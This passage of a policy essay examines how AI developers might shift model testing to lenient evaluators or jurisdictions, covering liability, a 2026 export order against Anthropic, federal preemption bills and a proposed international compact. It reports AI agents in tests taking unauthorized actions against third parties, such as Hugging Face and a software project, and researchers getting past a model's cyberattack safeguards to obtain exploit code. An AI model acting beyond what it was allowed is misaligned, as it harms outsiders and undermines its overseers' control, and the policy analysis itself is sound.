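A developer could switch to a more lenient evaluator without moving its model to new servers or its researchers out of San Francisco, because evaluators can connect remotely. It would only need to sign a contract with another firm, or give early access to one government's institute instead of another's. Vetting the new evaluator's security and waiting for it to learn the system would take some time and effort. The larger drawback would be the damage to the developer's reputation if people realized why it had switched.

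An evaluator can be lax in looking for dangerous abilities, which helps a developer that wants to release a model quickly. It can also be lax about containment, which makes tests cheaper and more realistic but puts outsiders at risk. A developer might want a thorough search for dangerous abilities and still not ask enough questions about containment. This may have happened with Anthropic, which was using Irregular's tests to find out how dangerous its models were.

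METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It wrote that this concern affected some of its judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator can therefore soften its work without any threat from the developer, much as officials may relax a rule because they expect a company to leave otherwise.

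Some evidence from 2026 also points against a race among evaluators. OpenAI first planned to have the investigators in its offices for two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. AISI published findings that embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic responded with a critical assessment of its own model. No developer is publicly known to have dropped an evaluator for being too strict.

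However, developers control when outsiders can test their models. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic had a good safety reason and briefly stopped its own tests too. But a company with worse motives could use the same power to keep evaluators away from a model it was worried about.

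### Legal protection for testers

A government that wanted to attract AI testing could offer protection from prosecution or lawsuits, which would be cheaper than a tax break. Countries already differ in how they treat people who look for security flaws. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge researchers who test computers in good faith. Since 2023, a Belgian law has protected such researchers if they meet certain conditions, including reporting what they find. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 contained no similar defense, and security firms campaigning for one have argued that the lack of it puts them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

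Some AI testing deserves protection. Outside researchers who probe a chatbot for dangerous behavior may break its terms of service, and the developer could close their accounts or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to punish researchers who do this work in good faith. Without such a promise, researchers may avoid the tests most likely to embarrass a company.

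Fear of lawsuits may also discourage disclosure. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face attack and gave investigators access, and California sued the company four months later. Another company might decide to investigate less thoroughly or write less down. If liability makes evaluators refuse to run risky tests, users could be the first to discover a model's dangerous abilities.

Protecting testers from claims by outsiders is much harder to justify. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, and the software maintainer had no contract with AISI. The failures behind these incidents included open connections, impossible tasks and weak monitoring, all of which testers could have addressed beforehand. Testers who have to pay for the damage have a reason to check the connection first. Broad protection would weaken that incentive, and developers could claim it for almost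 any internal activity by calling it a test.

Hosts would also find such a liability shield especially tempting to offer. Unlike a tax break, which reduces the host's own revenue, it can cost the host almost nothing if most of the people who lose the right to compensation live elsewhere. Rival hosts could match the offer just as cheaply. No jurisdiction has publicly offered to protect AI developers from claims by people their tests harm, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic deliberately kept patients' right to sue.

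Governments could protect useful testing by shielding good-faith researchers from prosecution and from suits by the developer whose model they examine, if the researchers contain the test, monitor it and report problems promptly. They could also bar courts from treating a voluntary incident report as an admission of fault. People harmed by the test could still claim damages, and insurance could cover the tester. Some testers would face large bills, but the cost would fall on those who can prevent the accident.

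### When the test and the victim are in different countries

The Record noted that the incidents had raised questions about liability. Existing law settles some of them, generally in ways that make it harder for a developer to escape responsibility by moving a test to another jurisdiction.

Courts in the EU and Britain usually decide civil claims under the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the act that caused it took place elsewhere. If a test in Arizona damaged a company's computers in France, a French court would normally apply French law, whatever protection Arizona had promised. American courts are less predictable. They commonly weigh where the injury occurred, where the defendant acted and where both sides are based, so the host state's legal protections could sometimes apply.

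The victim also needs a court that can hear the case. In the United States, a court generally cannot hear a claim against an out-of-state company just because the victim lives in the state. The company itself must have some relevant connection to the state. A developer whose agent happened to reach a website in Ohio could argue that it never directed anything at Ohio. The victim could still sue in the developer's home state, but that might be far away and might be the state offering the shield.

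A foreign judgment can also be hard to collect. OpenAI and Anthropic have customers and income in many countries, so they can't easily ignore one. A small company with all its assets in the host country could ignore it unless the host's courts agreed to enforce it, so moving to a country with a liability shield might protect that company.

American computer crime law can also cover attacks on computers abroad, and Britain's applies if either the offender or the target is in the country. But these laws generally require that a person intended or knew about the unauthorized access. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that about an engineer who believed an agent was confined to a simulation. Negligence claims fit these incidents better, though many fail if the victim suffered only financial loss. A false police tip may also cause no loss that a court can measure.

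Government testers are harder to sue from abroad. In 2017 a US appeals court ruled that an American could not sue Ethiopia in the United States over spyware on his computer in Maryland, because part of the alleged wrongdoing had happened overseas. If AISI's test had damaged an American's computer, Britain could raise the same defense, and the victim might have to sue in an English court.

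## Attempts to set one rule for every location

People can sue only after a test has harmed them, and those abroad may struggle to find a court that can make the tester pay. Governments can act earlier by holding a developer to the same rule wherever it works. Such a rule could come from the developer's home country, from a national legislature that overrides its states, or from an agreement among countries. In June 2026 the United States used its authority over an American company to control who could use two AI models anywhere in the world.

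### The June order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after President Trump asked developers to submit new models for voluntary testing. Both use the same underlying model. The company offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

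Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about the findings, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). An official told Axios that officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to either model.

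Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. Most export controls are public rules about types of goods and their destinations, but in an is-informed letter the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a particular export needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

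The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. And a regulation about a few countries' intelligence services is a weak basis for a license requirement that covers Canadians.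 An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### Why a ban on foreign users shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to know each user's nationality, whereas a company that ships chips knows where each shipment is going. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". A French engineer in San Francisco and Anthropic's own foreign employees were therefore treated the same as a customer in Paris.

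Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. A U.S. billing address, for example, does not prove that a customer is American. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same attack demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

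Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but other researchers could easily repeat the comparison. If the comparison is right, the shutdown denied attackers almost nothing they could have gained from this technique. Officials may have feared that someone would find a more serious way around the safeguards. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger, which is a reason to withhold a powerful model even if its safeguards work.

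### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to a list of trusted partners without a license. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable the next day.

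By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company announced that it would

- give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- quickly notify officials of serious ways around those safeguards
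- provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- work with other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement before launching GPT-5.6. It showed the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, released it on June 26 only to partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a "short-term step". Trump's order of June 2 had made testing voluntary and avoided a licensing system, but OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because Anthropic had just lost its best product.

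*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that leaders of frontier companies soon complained that the improvised approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Some had donated heavily to Trump because they expected him to leave AI alone. Their complaint was reasonable, because a developer could not look up how capable a model had to be before officials would intervene, or how long a decision would take. It was also unclear whether the government would treat competitors alike. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Just Security notes speculation that the administration was singling the company out. Anthropic asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

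### What control by the home country can reach

The June order was hard to avoid by moving abroad. Anthropic would have needed a license to move its model to a data center in Ireland, and would still have needed one to give French customers access from there. Because an export control restricts moving a model out of the country, it addresses arbitrage more directly than a state law can. The US government would find it much harder to control a new company founded abroad with its own model.

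But the order had little to do with safe testing. Americans could legally have kept using both models, and Anthropic could have let its American staff run any test. Mythos 5 acted against a real software project in a British government test less than four weeks after the order ended. If the order had still been in force, AISI would have needed an American license for that test, but officials might have granted one to a close ally without asking whether the test needed an internet connection.

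Home-country control also gives one government power over everyone else's access. Semafor reported that European officials and other American allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. That dependence gives governments more reason to attract developers, perhaps with lighter rules, or to rely on models they can download. Frequent use of such orders could therefore increase the competition between hosts that a single rule is supposed to end.

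### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The United States has less control over models that foreign companies develop, but it can limit the hardware they use. American rules already stopped Chinese companies from importing the most advanced Nvidia chips. Companies got around this by renting the same chips over the internet from data centers in other countries.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule affects every host that depends on American chips. A country that ignores it to attract Chinese customers to its data centers risks its future supply of chips. The United States could impose the rule without an international agreement because it controls a product that all the competing hosts want.

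Enforcement depends on data center operators knowing who their customers are, but a Chinese company could try to rent through a subsidiary or a broker. Chips can also reach China illegally. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had not known about it. Chinese developers can also use chips made in China, which American licenses do not cover.

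The rule also has a different purpose from a safety law. It slows down Chinese developers whether they are careful or careless. An American company could still rent the same foreign data center for a dangerous test.

### A federal minimum and a federal ceiling

Congress has much more power over American states than any country has over another. It could set a minimum federal standard, which every state must apply but any state may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more.

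A federal minimum can help both states in the earlier example. Suppose again that a quarter of the harm stays with the host. Without a federal rule, both states chose light rules and got −1 each. Suppose a federal minimum cuts the harm under the lightest legal rules from 12 to 4. A state with a strict neighbor still gains by dropping to the minimum (it gets 9 instead of 4), and a state whose neighbor has dropped gains by following (3 instead of −3). Both settle at the minimum and get 3 each. They would have got 4 each if both had stayed strict, so the minimum recovers most of the loss.

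A ceiling at the same level would give the same result in this example, because neither state would have gone higher. It would restrict a state like Illinois more, because Illinois has little to lose as a host and can demand audits from developers based elsewhere. A ceiling with no real standard beneath it would be worse than either, because it would stop states from setting strict rules while leaving lax states free to compete.

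### The executive order against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to restrain state regulation of AI. He argued that having many separate state rules could cause the country to lose its lead over China. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump relied on pressure. He directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". He also told the Commerce Department to list problematic laws and threatened to withhold some federal grants, including money for broadband. The White House said it would not target laws against fraud or laws protecting consumers and children.

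Six months later, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, ABC News reported. Legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them sponsored by Republicans. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois audit law, responded to Trump's threat by saying that Illinois is "pretty independent."

The order may still have discouraged state legislators from introducing some bills. They had also retreated from broader rules, such as liability for biased AI systems, but much of that was due to governors' vetoes.

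### From preemption to three bills without it

Only Congress could give Trump the single national rule he wanted. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its most disputed provision would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It covered only laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

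Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, audit models or report incidents, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The sponsors aimed this clause at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In return, the largest developers would have had to hire a licensed independent verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

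The secretary could then have suspended a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, subject to appeal in court. No federal official could have restricted a model because of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. That limit would have answered some of the industry's complaints about the June order, though an administration might still have argued that an export control rested on different grounds.

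A Senate draft in September combined the power to block unsafe models with preemption of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, however, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals had appeared. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. That summer's testing incidents probably made it harder to argue for taking powers away from the states.

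All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in these ways:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Main control | Outside verification, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use or release |
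| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Republican support | No Republican sponsor | No Republican sponsor | One sponsor (Maloy) |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with the risks of testing itself. Government evaluators would see a model before the company used it internally, whereas the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which can come after internal use. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Because these rules would apply nationwide, a developer could not avoid them by moving from California to Texas.

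Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The bills are also far from becoming law. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption want developers to face one set of requirements. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Rep. Scott Peters of California praising the July bill for its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards". A national regulator could also combine test results with classified intelligence and negotiate with foreign governments in ways that no state can match. It could afford specialists that most states would struggle to hire.

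Differences between state laws are a small problem for frontier developers so far, because the three laws share most of their definitions. The problem would grow if states imposed contradictory requirements, for example if one required developers to publish details of a model's weaknesses and another required them to keep those details secret. Congress could resolve such conflicts as they arose without banning every stricter state rule in advance.

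Supporters of state powers doubt that Congress will set strong standards or keep them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They wanted a "strong floor" that left states free to go further, and they warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

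Recent events support that concern. A new president revoked the previous president's AI safety order, but state laws stay in force when the presidency changes. States can also try out rules that the national government later adopts. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. The summer's incidents may have influenced the federal deadline more than Illinois did, but the deadline shows that Washington found the idea workable enough to use.

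The June draft limited preemption to three years as a compromise, so that states could regulate again afterward if they were dissatisfied with the federal rules. But less than three years passed between the introduction of California's SB 1047 and the signing of the Illinois law, so a pause of that length could have prevented everything the three states did.

A federal minimum seems better than a federal ceiling while national standards are untested. A minimum addresses the problem that competition creates, because it stops any state from attracting developers by offering rules weaker than that minimum. A ceiling would keep states from being too strict, but the modest duties in current state laws give little evidence that they are.

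### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Federal law cannot stop countries from competing with each other. On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Britain hopes to conclude it in 2027, when it leads the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what governments would agree to ensure:

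- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other governments, which would help countries that have no evaluators of their own.

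The promise on incidents would have to come with a duty to monitor tests, because Anthropic had not itself noticed the cases that took longest to be reported. The standards would also have to cover government evaluators, since a test run by AISI itself went wrong in July.

Nobody yet knows how to keep the promise that AI will do what people want. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI's leaders wrote to Burnham the day before that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. For now, governments can promise only to watch for failures and keep the ability to intervene.

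The announcement mentions no penalties, and G20 agreements are normally political commitments rather than treaties. Without penalties, a government could gain by breaking the agreement whenever most of the harm from the tests it hosts would occur in other countries.

Governments could enforce the compact by refusing to admit a model to their markets unless its tests, wherever they took place, met the agreed standard. American regulators similarly accept foreign drug trials only if the trials followed certain rules. Refusing market access would work for models that companies want to sell, but governments would need powers over the developer or its hardware to enforce the compact on models that stay inside a company.

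Burnham also has to persuade governments that want different things. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. The G20 works by consensus, and the president of Argentina, a member, has promised to keep AI unregulated.

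Britain could instead assemble a smaller group of willing countries. They would find it easier to agree on strict terms, but the countries most likely to offer light rules would not join.

### What a country outside an agreement could still host

Suppose the United States, China, the EU and Britain all signed an agreement with real penalties, and a smaller country refused. How much business it could attract would depend on what developers wanted to do there:

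| Activity | What the developer would need | How members could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | A very large supply of advanced chips and electricity, and experienced researchers | Refuse licenses for the chips |
| Testing or using a closed model from a member country | A copy of the weights or remote access | Require a license to send the weights abroad or give access to them |
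| Selling a model in member countries | Customers there | Admit only models that meet the agreed standard |
| Adapting and testing a downloaded model | Far fewer chips and a small team | Almost no way to prevent it |

The country would have the most trouble attracting a new frontier training run. The necessary chips come from a few suppliers, and a large data center is hard to hide. Staff are easier to move, but a developer would have to persuade hundreds of specialists to leave San Francisco or London. It would also need investors who accepted that it would lose most of the world's customers. A country that already had a large data center would be in a stronger position, at least until its chips became obsolete.

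Testing is easier to relocate than training because it usually takes much less computing power and researchers can connect remotely. The agreement would therefore need to cover what a member's companies do abroad as well as what happens within its borders. Penalizing the developer in California would be more useful than protesting to the government of the country where the servers are.

### Models that anyone can download

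All these controls are weaker for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The Commerce Department could pressure Anthropic into shutting off Fable because users reached it through the company's servers. Nobody could shut off Kimi K2.7 this way, because copies were already on computers around the world. Reddie notes that American export restrictions have so far not covered open-weight models, because nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

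National laws have the same gap. A regulator could stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model, but an emergency order after publication would leave every existing copy in place. A ban on offering the model in the United States might keep large companies from using it, but it would do little to stop a small group that had already downloaded the weights and removed the safeguards.

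The country outside the agreement could therefore host work on any open-weight model that its computers could run. If such models trail the best closed ones by six months, controls on a closed model provide about six months before similar abilities become available everywhere. The controls would only postpone the danger unless software companies used that time to fix the flaws that the closed model had found, as Anthropic's partners do with Mythos.

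Open-weight models also have advantages for safety. Outside researchers can test them without the developer's permission, and a country that relies on one does not lose it when the US government changes its policy. A ban on all open-weight models would give up these benefits even for the many models that pose little danger. An agreement could instead require tests of the most capable models before release, when a government can still stop it. China would need to take part, because Chinese companies make many of the most capable open-weight models and American regulators cannot inspect them before release.
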